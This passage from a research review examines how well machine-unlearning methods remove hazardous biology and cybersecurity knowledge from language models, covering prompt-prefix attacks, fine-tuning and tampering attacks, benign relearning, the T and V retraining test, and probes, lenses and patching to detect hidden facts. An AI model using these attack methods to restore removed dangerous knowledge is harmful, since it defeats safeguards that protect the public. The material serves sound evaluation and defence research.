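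NPO was the hardest method to reverse, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in it. It also damaged general ability more than RMU did, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%. That damage probably doesn't fully explain why NPO was harder to reverse, because DPO lowered MMLU further, to 49.7%, and was easier to reverse. But the NPO model fully recovered the harmful knowledge after training on 1,000 harmless examples, so its resistance is better evidence that the knowledge was hard to reach than that it was gone.

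### Correct letters and correct sentences

A model can recover its multiple-choice score without recovering the ability to answer in its own words. Feng, Xu and colleagues report that the prefix attack gave a score of 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the answer, but only 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Fine-tuned NPO models also recovered well when the test compared the probabilities of the letters, but less well when it compared the probabilities of the answer texts.

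Łucki and colleagues noticed the same problem. Some of their prefixes made the RMU model converse normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that produced the highest multiple-choice scores did not always restore readable text.

A score of 53.9% over more than a thousand questions is far too high for chance, so some knowledge must be influencing the choice of letter. But a user who wants instructions would get little from the model. The letter score is therefore the better test of whether knowledge remains, while the written answers better indicate how useful the attack would be.

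Feng, Xu and colleagues also raise the possibility that the prefix itself contained the answers. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the correct letter for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. The answers would therefore fit in the prefix, but this does not show that they were there. Łucki and colleagues used only six questions to search for the prefix, so the search had no direct feedback on the others.

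Their experiment is a better argument. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to find a prefix for that copy. Adding the prefix to the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers over from the copy, or it may have helped a small model use knowledge it already had. Repeating the search with a copy that had never seen the test would help distinguish these explanations.

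Evaluators should run every attack on the original model too. If that model's score also rises, part of the unlearned model's gain does not come from recovering forgotten knowledge.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues covered more methods and attacks, using Llama 3 8B. They applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model while training with each. With one publicly released model added, they had 65 models, and they ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on all of them. The table shows WMDP biology scores, from 0 to 1, for the best version from each of five methods. The last column is a score for written conversation, which reflects both fluency and knowledge.

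| Method | Clean | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

ELM trains a model to answer as if it had no expertise in the subject. Representation rerouting is the Circuit Breakers defence, used here for unlearning. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that later training is less able to restore the knowledge. The other three methods reached 0.64 or 0.65 under tampering.

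Prompt attacks alone restored at most 30% of the score a model had lost to unlearning, and that was for ELM. Tampering restored at least 70% for every method except TAR. ELM and RMU had similar clean scores, 0.24 and 0.26, but tampering restored all of ELM's lost score and 70% of RMU's, so the clean scores did not predict this difference.

A single update on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. According to the abstract, 16 training steps are enough to undo unlearning, although the appendix lists some runs of up to 50. The GCG prompt search needed at least 5,120 passes through the model, many times more than the fine-tuning attacks.

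TAR recovered only 19% of its lost score, but its conversation score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues found that it often had trouble with basic fluency, so its resistance to tampering is not very impressive.

### Tampering as a warning about unknown prompts

Weight attacks may be relevant even to a model released only through a chat service. Its users cannot change the weights, but they may find prompts that nobody tried before release. Che and colleagues propose using tampering results as a cautious estimate of what such prompts could achieve.

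Someone who can change the weights can also leave them alone and change only the prompt, so the strongest possible attack with full access is at least as strong as the strongest prompt attack. A particular fine-tuning run may be much weaker than the best possible attack, so it isn't guaranteed to match the strongest prompt attack. Evaluators have to check by experiment whether the runs they have the resources for give a high enough estimate.

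In the experiment by Che and colleagues, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack that their co-authors had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success across the models, which suggests that many attacks exploit overlapping weaknesses. The success of milder tampering, such as disturbing the activations, deleting weights or training on Wikipedia text, tracked the success of prompt attacks most closely. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that already used prompt attacks raised the correlation between its predictions and the worst prompt result from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is modest, and fine-tuning seems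 more useful as a high estimate of the worst prompt result than as a precise forecast.

The high estimate can be far too high for a closed model. Representation rerouting scored 0.66 under tampering but only 0.28 under the best prompt attack, and nobody knows whether a better prompt would close that gap. Fine-tuning can teach knowledge as well as expose it, so some tests retrain a model on some forgotten facts and score it on others. A low score after tampering would be more informative than a high one, but TAR was the only method that achieved one, and its model was barely usable.

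The estimate can also be too low. All 65 models came from one original model and only eight methods, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent tests. Che and colleagues repeated the study on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which were either the standard release or had been trained further to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the single-message prompt attacks, but the results of the two were not clearly correlated. Cascade, a private attack that uses several messages, often did better than tampering.

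The predictions did not carry over well to other tasks either. After Che and colleagues controlled for the models' ordinary WMDP scores, tampering results on WMDP did little to predict performance on a separate biology test from the UK institute. A developer using tampering as a warning should therefore run it on the capability of interest and still test conversations with several messages.

### A damaged model can look safe

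An unlearned model may fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it can no longer answer most questions on any subject. In the study by Che and colleagues, the model unlearned with gradient difference had one of the lowest clean WMDP scores, at 0.25, but its conversation score had also fallen from 0.78 to 0.13. Its low WMDP score could therefore reflect a general loss of ability rather than a loss of biology knowledge in particular.

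In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) unlearned hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B and recorded the highest score under three prompt attacks. With RMU, the score rose only from 25.0% to 28.1%, a fraction recovered of 7%, which they describe as robust erasure. With SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the clean score was almost the same, 26.1%, but it rose to 60.1% under attack, a fraction recovered of 79%.

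The same RMU model also did much worse on harmless material. Its MMLU score fell from 60% to 40%. Its score on 100 safe questions about neighbouring areas of biology, written by GPT-5.2, fell from 100% to 26%, about the level of random guessing. Diamant and colleagues did not have biologists check these questions, but the original model's perfect score suggests that they were easy, which makes the fall more striking. RMU may have made the model unable to use biology of any kind, and the study did not test whether fine-tuning would undo this.

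A general benchmark can miss such damage. When Diamant and colleagues tested the public RMU version of Zephyr, its MMLU score was only about one point below the original's, but its score on the safe biology questions dropped from 98% to 47%. Few MMLU questions are close enough to the forgotten material to reveal the damage.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that unlearned models also misbehave when one word from the forget set appears in an otherwise ordinary question. Łucki and colleagues saw this when they asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria. Its answer began with sensible advice about washing hands and then broke down into repeated fragments.

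Damage also makes later recovery hard to interpret. In a small, informal replication from 2026, a researcher tested six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. Removing a direction from the activations recovered 57% to 64% of the lost WMDP biology score for three of them and 19% for a fourth. The researcher did not confirm any recovery for the other two, which had been unlearned with gradient difference and a variant of NPO.

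The researcher then trained all six on school mathematics problems. The gradient difference model's WMDP score rose from 26% to 54%, so the failure of the first attack had not shown that the knowledge was gone. But its MMLU score also rose, from 25% to 55%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it biology, and the simplest explanation is that the training repaired its general ability to answer questions. Some of the WMDP gain may reflect hazardous knowledge the model had kept, and some may come from the repaired model's ability to reject implausible options.

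### An attack can damage the model it tests

An attack can also break the model, which may hide knowledge that is still there. Łucki and colleagues removed directions from every layer of an NPO model unlearned on cybersecurity. Its WMDP score fell from 32.7% to 23.4%, a fraction recovered of −94%. Its MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 25.6%, close to chance, so the attack had destroyed the model's general ability. When they removed a direction at only one layer, the WMDP score rose to 35.0% and the MMLU score stayed at 55.4%.

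Diamant and colleagues report that a Zephyr model unlearned with SimNPO scored 45.6% on biology without an attack and at most 41.4% under attack. Reporting only the attacked score would make this model look safer than it was.

When example questions and answers were added to the prompt, the Llama models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO both scored exactly 24.67% on biology, or 314 correct answers out of 1,273. Two damaged models are unlikely to match so exactly by chance. Both had probably begun choosing the same letter for every question, in which case their scores don't show whether they still knew any biology.

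Evaluators can catch both kinds of damage by measuring general ability before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing safeguards, counts tampering as successful only if the model keeps most of its general capabilities. Evaluators also need to test safe knowledge in related subjects, because a model can lose half its score there while its score on a general benchmark barely changes.

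### High forgetting scores and high attack scores

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared clean and adversarial results on TOFU. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on all of TOFU's invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. For the clean result, they used TOFU's statistical test to compare the model with a reference model that was never taught about those two. A score near 1 means the test detects almost no difference.

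For the adversarial result, another model wrote prompts in eight styles for each of 40 questions and retried the ones that failed. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

| Method | Clean forgetting score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
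| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

AltPO trains the model away from correct answers and towards plausible alternatives. All four methods look successful in the middle column, but their attack success rates were at most 15 points below the original model's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good clean scores can create a false sense of security.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the gap is less certain. "Direct" prompts succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time, about as often as several styles that used role-play or false authority. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the two tests measure forgetting. One compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and the other counts written answers that reveal at least part of the correct one.

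The judge also made mistakes. One person checked ten of its decisions and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. Its scores also correlated at 0.92 with word overlap, which can be high even when an answer is wrong.

Some of the questions were easy. In the paper's main example, an unlearned model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had not been trained on text about him could guess this from his name.

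When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages without any attack, only 2.95% of answers counted as leaks. They detected leaks in this test by word overlap alone, which would have missed correct answers in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese if they compared those answers with English text. All three languages had a leak rate of zero. The low overall figure is therefore weak evidence that translation fails to bring out the knowledge.

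The most important missing result is the never-taught reference's score under the same attacks. If that model reached 70% through guessing and false alarms, NPO's 72.8% would be close to the score of a model that lacks the capability. If it reached only 25%, NPO would have kept about three-quarters of the original model's lead over the reference.

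## Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing the others

Whenever a model gives supposedly forgotten answers after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it those answers again. Evaluators can make this less likely by training on only a few examples, or on harmless ones, but such limited training may fail to bring out knowledge the model still has.

Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, then test it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. This lets them train on hundreds of relevant examples without revealing the test answers.

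### The T and V test

The test needs independent facts. Someone who knew all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, should still be unable to work out the missing one. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The evaluator then takes four steps:

1. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V.
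2. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
4. Test it on V.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold such answers, retraining on T should undo that habit and restore the answers to V as well. T does not contain the answers to V, so if unlearning removed the facts, the score on V should stay near chance. A high score on V therefore shows that the weights still contained information about those facts after unlearning, which means the facts had not been removed under Deeb and Roger's mutual-information definition.

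They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using four sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU uses subjects from the general-knowledge benchmark, grouped so that the groups have little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Deeb and Roger filtered out questions that test skills and questions that resemble each other.
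- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. The model learned these by fine-tuning just before the experiment.

For each set, they used five groups of 157 facts. Four groups (628 facts) formed T and the fifth formed V, and they repeated each test with a different choice of V. For unlearning, they tried gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on false statements made from the wrong multiple-choice options. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. The main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the material they were supposed to keep.

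### Facts learned in pretraining

Llama had learned the facts in Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped during pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text. On these three sets, retraining on T recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on V for every method, so most of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

Stronger unlearning did not remove the facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on Years until the model's accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the level of guessing, but retraining on T still brought back a high score on V.

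The 88% figure is a simple ratio:

recovery rate = (V accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (V accuracy of the original model after retraining).

Both models get the same retraining, so practice with the question format helps both. But the recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing, the recovery rate is 25/70, or 36%. A reader could easily think about a third of the knowledge came back.

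Subtracting the guessing score of 25% from both accuracies before dividing fixes this. If the original score was 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored 61.6%. The corrected rate is (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 81%. The correction is small for a result this high but much larger for a low one. Ideally, the subtracted score would come from a never-taught reference model retrained on T, because that model might score slightly above 25%.

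### Random birthdays

For the birthdays, however, the recovery rate after retraining on T was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. It was still high for RMU.

If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, a rate below 35% corresponds to an accuracy below 35%. Deeb and Roger also trained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays on T, and its best score on V was 31.2%. The retrained unlearned models therefore did almost no better than a model that had never learned the birthdays. The 31.2% score may be above 25% through luck, because Deeb and Roger report the best result across six learning rates and six passes through the data, and a single score on 157 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

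An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that the test recovered the birthdays. A reviewer's question then led Deeb and Roger to find that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment, most of the recovery disappeared for the unlearning methods gradient difference and random incorrect answer.

The corrected result suggests that unlearning can remove some facts, at least if the model learned them recently. It also shows that the T and V test does not recover knowledge from every model. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. However, the model learned the birthdays later than the other facts, and the birthdays are also random and unconnected to anything else it knows. With only one such dataset, it is hard to tell which difference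 matters more.

Either way, the result is a problem for TOFU and other benchmarks that use fine-tuned facts, because a method that passes them may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining. Failing on fine-tuned facts, as RMU did on the birthdays, is more informative than passing.

### Whether T can teach the answers to V

Feng, Xu and colleagues' experiment with TOFU suggests that questions can share patterns even when the facts they ask about are independent, which could distort the results of this test too. For example, if the wrong options in Years tended to be later than the correct one, a model could learn to favour earlier years and score above 25% without knowing any history.

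Feng, Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible during a test and report the amount they allowed, called the "injection budget". Deeb and Roger answer that the amount doesn't matter if none of the information is relevant to V. That holds only if the questions are as independent as the facts. The never-taught model's 31.2% supports that independence for the birthdays, but the same check can't be done for the pretraining facts, because every version of Llama 3 was trained on text about the 20th century.

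Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later provided an indirect check in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran the T and V test on Llama 3.1 8B, using Years and a further filtered version of WMDP-Deduped. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RMU and for the most resistant type of model they tested, which combines three newer techniques.

| Questions | Original model | RMU, before and after retraining on T | Combined method, before and after retraining on T |
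|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

After retraining on T, the combined method's models scored less than seven points above chance on V. If T had taught the answers to V, these models should have improved much more. Most of RMU's score, which was 25 to 39 points above chance, must therefore have come from knowledge still in its weights. This check is imperfect because a model that resists relearning may also be slow to pick up patterns in the questions. But the combined method's models scored nearly as well as the original on MMLU, so they had not lost their general abilities.

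The uncorrected ratio can be misleading. On biology, dividing 26.4 by the original model's 64.0 gives a recovery rate of 41%, but correcting for guessing lowers this to about 4%. For RMU, the corrected rates are 64% on biology and 91% on both cybersecurity and Years.

The format of the retraining data can also affect the test. Feng, Xu and colleagues retrained two unlearned models on harmless biology, once as multiple-choice questions and once as ordinary text. The models tended to recover with fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who tries only one format may therefore underestimate how much knowledge is left.

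### Relearning speed and its control

A simpler test is to count the training steps or examples a model needs to regain a forgotten fact. If it relearns quickly, the knowledge was probably still there. Deeb and Roger object that this test has no reliable baseline. A model that recovers a fact in 50 steps might have kept it, or the fact might be easy enough to learn in 50 steps without any prior knowledge of it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to give the same training to a reference model that was never taught the fact and see whether the unlearned model improves faster.

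Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and then tried to make it forget some atypical airplanes, which a model has trouble recognising unless it has trained on them. Several unlearning methods appeared to succeed, because they lowered accuracy on these images to around 50%, about the same as a model retrained without them. The retrained model presumably recognised the images that looked enough like other airplanes.

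Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten images. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at 50%. The models therefore could not have learned to recognise these images from the retain set, so the unlearned models must have kept something the retrained model never had.

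When the images to be forgotten were typical, the unlearned models behaved much like the retrained one, because any good classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane. An evaluator who tested only typical images would have missed the problem. The equivalent mistake with language models would be to test facts that are easy to guess.

A model can also relearn more slowly than the control, as *UNO* (2025) found in experiments with image generators. The test retrained unlearned models for 50 steps on 20 examples of what they had forgotten. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they all recovered less than a model retrained without the forgotten digits. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they all recovered more, which is evidence of leftover knowledge. The MNIST result is harder to interpret, because a model that had simply lost the knowledge should learn about as fast as one that never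 had it. Unlearning seems to have made the digits harder for those models to learn than if they had never seen them.

Without a control, even a full recovery can leave it unclear whether a model retained the knowledge or relearned it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Yi-6B, a language model, once on the entire forget set. For two of the methods, accuracy on that set returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally. They call such forgetting "reversible", but training on the forget set can teach the material again, and they compared the result with the original model instead of a model that had never learned the material. This objection applies less to their experiments with retained or unrelated text, in which the models also recovered but needed more examples.

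### Benign relearning

Knowledge can also return when someone fine-tunes a model on data that does not contain the answers, as happened with ten harmless examples in the Zephyr experiments. Many companies let customers fine-tune their models, so a customer may undo unlearning without intending to.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested what they called "benign relearning" in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They unlearned hazardous material from Zephyr-7B, then trained it on general public information related to 15 WMDP questions, which they checked did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 rated the model's written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. A model unlearned with gradient difference averaged 1.09 before the extra training and 5.2 after it, and one unlearned with NPO went from 1 to 5.08.

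Hu and colleagues did not give the same text to a model that had never been taught the facts, so some of the increase may come from the model writing fluently about the right topic again, which would raise the rating even if the details were wrong. The result for RMU also depended on the measure. They could restore the RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

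A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues shows more clearly how related text can bring knowledge back. They trained Llama 2 7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so it never saw "Mark" follow. The model gave "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the link between them, so making "Anthony" likely again also brought back "Mark".

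Even retraining on gibberish brought the pair back in 9% of tests, and retraining on lists of female names did so in 20%. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the new text is related to the forgotten text. In a later benchmark, largely the same group reported that closeness of topic was the main factor.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They point out that the benchmark's sets of text differed in size, so models trained on larger sets got more updates. When they gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about the characters.

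They then tested the effects of topic and sentence structure separately on TOFU. Llama 2 7B first unlearned ten invented authors and was then tested on some of their full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same people, such as where they were born. The other contained questions in the same form as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in...?") but about different people. For a model unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about different people restored the names after only a few steps. Training on the questions about the same people restored none, even after many steps and even though those questions contained the names being tested.

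This seems to happen because unlearning mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. Yoon, Hong and colleagues checked this by giving the model the opening of the answer, "The full name of the fictitious author born in ... is". The model completed it with the correct name in about 90% of cases, without any retraining. Training on similar sentences probably restores the wording, and the names then follow, just as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

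A further experiment makes re-teaching an unlikely explanation. The researchers took a passage about an enzyme that Zephyr had unlearned and replaced the key terms with unrelated words such as "caravans" and "kayaks". After training on this nonsense, the model's answers about the real enzyme were almost as good as before unlearning, although the test had only a handful of questions.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues also compared unlearning with safety training. Models trained with DPO, or trained to reply "I don't know", stopped giving the authors' names sooner than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. But when the researchers then trained all the models on similar sentences about other authors, the safety-trained models recovered almost all the names within a few steps, while the unlearned models recovered fewer. So a method that suppresses answers quickly may be the easiest to reverse.

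Paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning made the forgotten facts much harder to recover. After 50 unlearning steps on varied versions of the questions, relearning recovered no names, and supplying the opening of the answer no longer helped. Unlearning on the paraphrased set also did less damage to the model's other knowledge. These experiments used facts taught by fine-tuning, so they may overstate how well paraphrasing would work on knowledge from pretraining.

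### Slow relearning is not proof of removal

Some defences are designed to make fine-tuning difficult, so a model can appear to have lost knowledge that it is only slow to recover. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. Deeb and Roger tested a model provided by RepNoise's developers, using a wider range of training settings than in their other tests. With the best settings, it scored as well on V as the original model did after the same kind of training. An evaluator who tried only a few settings could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge had been removed.

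Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, brought back forgotten names faster than training all the weights did. A defence that withstands one kind of training may therefore fail against another that needs fewer resources.

The same caution applies to the near-chance scores that Xiao and colleagues report. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes a model's activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change in those directions. Their method instead concentrates the changes in directions with little variation. In their mathematical approximation, the share of a change that n relearning steps reverse is

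1 − exp(−c·σ²·n),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the change along it reverses 100 times as fast. According to this formula, the changes made by the new method would also reverse eventually. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the training signal along low-variance directions tends to cancel out, so an attacker could not reliably rebuild them even with unlimited steps. Their experiments can't settle this because they used a limited amount of retraining. They also leave attacks through prompts to future work.

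Another promising method edits embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, combined such edits with changes to deeper layers to erase 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on paragraphs about each erased concept. Its accuracy on four-option questions about these concepts reached only 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. This is impressive because the paragraphs could have retaught some of the answers. But the model also got only 76% of questions on neighbouring topics right, compared with 91% for a version with only noise added to the same embeddings.

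The T and V test might also miss knowledge if a model hides each fact separately, because retraining on T works by undoing something that T and V have in common. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation with the birthdays. They taught the facts to one half of a model's layers, then used gradient difference on the other half to hide some birthdays while keeping others. The hidden facts must have stayed in the weights, because unlearning never touched the layers that had learned them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The test worked on this fairly selective kind of hiding, but Deeb and Roger expect that it could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the model.

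The test is also unsuitable for most skills. An evaluator can divide historical dates into independent groups, but someone who practises one half of a programming course will get better at the other half. If a model could code again after training on one half, the evaluator could not tell whether it had kept the skill or relearned it.

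## Reading a model's internals, and checking the tests on models whose state is known

An evaluator can look for the facts under test in the activations a model produces as it processes a question. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it avoids reteaching the model those facts. The usual tools are linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching. All of them can miss knowledge that is present, so researchers have begun to check them on models whose state they know in advance.

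### Linear probes

Suppose a developer has trained a model to withhold the birthplaces of 100 people. When the model reads a person's name, each layer produces a list of numbers, x. A linear probe gives every candidate city c a score,

score(c) = w_c · x + b_c,

and picks the city with the highest one. The evaluator trains the weights w and b on some of the people and tests the probe on the others. If it names their cities more often than chance would allow, the activations carry information about where those people were born.

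A probe can also learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, a control task that gives the items random labels so that a probe can only get them right by memorising. A useful probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task. Belinkov (2021) reports in the review *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to pass this check and more complex ones tend to fail it.

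But linear probes miss facts that a model stores nonlinearly. For example, a model might represent "yes" by giving two activations the same sign and "no" by giving them opposite signs. The sign of their product always gives the right answer, but no weighted sum of the activations separates the two cases. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a failed probe as weak evidence that the fact is absent. The failure shows only that a linear rule could not find the fact at the layer tested.

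Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough to trace completely. It compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, and they trained it to stop reporting one feature. When this training could change the compression step, a linear probe for the feature did only about as well as chance afterward, but more flexible predictors still detected it. When the compression step was held fixed, resetting a single number in the output layer restored much of the network's ability to detect the feature. Another change also made the output larger, but mainly on inputs that lacked the feature. A stronger response therefore shows recovery only if it is also correct.

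Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) used a more flexible probe on language models. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output layer on 80% of the questions to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations, then tested it on the other 20%. RMU had looked robust to linear probes on WMDP, but this probe recovered more from RMU models than from NPO models. On a MUSE-News question about the year of a stag party, an NPO model answered 2004, while the probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. A probe this large can learn patterns in the answers, and some years are easy to guess, so the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to the same probe trained on a model that never saw the articles.

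### The logit lens

A language model builds up its prediction layer by layer. Each layer adds its result to a running vector h, and after the last layer the output weights W_U turn that vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this final step early:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W_U,

where LayerNorm rescales the vector. If "Paris" scores high in the middle of the network and low at the end, the later layers have probably suppressed it. The lens involves no training, so unlike a probe it cannot learn the answer itself.

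The logit lens relies on the middle layers representing information in the same way as the last one, which they often don't. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for several families of models. In two of the models they tested, its top choice in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token. Their alternative, the tuned lens, applies a learned translation, A·h + b, to each layer's hidden state h before applying the output weights. The translation is trained to match the model's own final predictions instead of the correct answers, so training does little to teach it facts the model lacks.

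### Activation patching

Patching changes a model's activations to see what happens, whereas probes and lenses only observe them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The evaluator runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the city.

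If patching an activation does not change the answer, the information may still be in the model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another part of the network may do the same job, the new activation may not fit its surroundings, or the information may be spread over many places. A changed answer can also mislead, because patching along one direction can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to store the fact, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows. The direction may combine a component that differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Because the first component differs between the prompts, patching along the combined direction activates the second.

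Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch between models instead of between prompts. They start with a model that knows all the facts and replace its activations at one layer with those of a never-taught reference. The log-probability of the correct answer falls by some amount, Δ_ref. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model and get a second fall, Δ_unl. The erasure score for the layer is

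Δ_unl / Δ_ref,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the reference's activations lower the log-probability by 2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the score is 0.25, so most of the fact is still there. The overall score averages the layers and gives more weight to those with a larger Δ_ref.

This method can find knowledge that the logit lens misses. One model had learned to reply "I don't know" to TOFU questions, including one whose answer was "historical fiction". The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, which suggests nearly complete removal, but patching gave only 0.21. According to Lee and colleagues, the scores differ because unlearning changed how the middle layers represent the fact, so the original output weights could no longer decode it but the remaining layers of the full model could.

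Their score also outperformed 19 other measures at distinguishing 30 models trained on the forgotten authors from 30 never trained on them. But none of the models in the first group had been built to hide what they had learned, so this comparison does not show that the score can tell hidden facts from absent ones. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its measure of how consistently a model's activations change when a question names a particular subject separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, however, higher values went with more recoverable knowledge under some attacks and less under others.

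### Building a model that hides facts

To check whether a test can detect hidden knowledge, an evaluator needs a model that no longer outputs a fact but is known to still contain it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights, 12 layers) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million weights, 28 layers).

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each one a birthplace, chosen from 12 cities that the models represent as single tokens. The models had to forget 48 of these people and remember 60, and they never learned about the other 48, who served as a control. With 12 cities, random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The study compared three kinds of model:

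- The present model learned the birthplaces of all 108 people until it got practically every one right.
- The never-taught model learned only the 60 people to be remembered. Kaleem trained three versions, which differed only in their random starting conditions.
- The hidden models started as copies of the present model and went through unlearning with NPO, but Kaleem froze their lower layers. In GPT-2, only the last layer or the last three could change. In Qwen3, it was the last one or the last seven.

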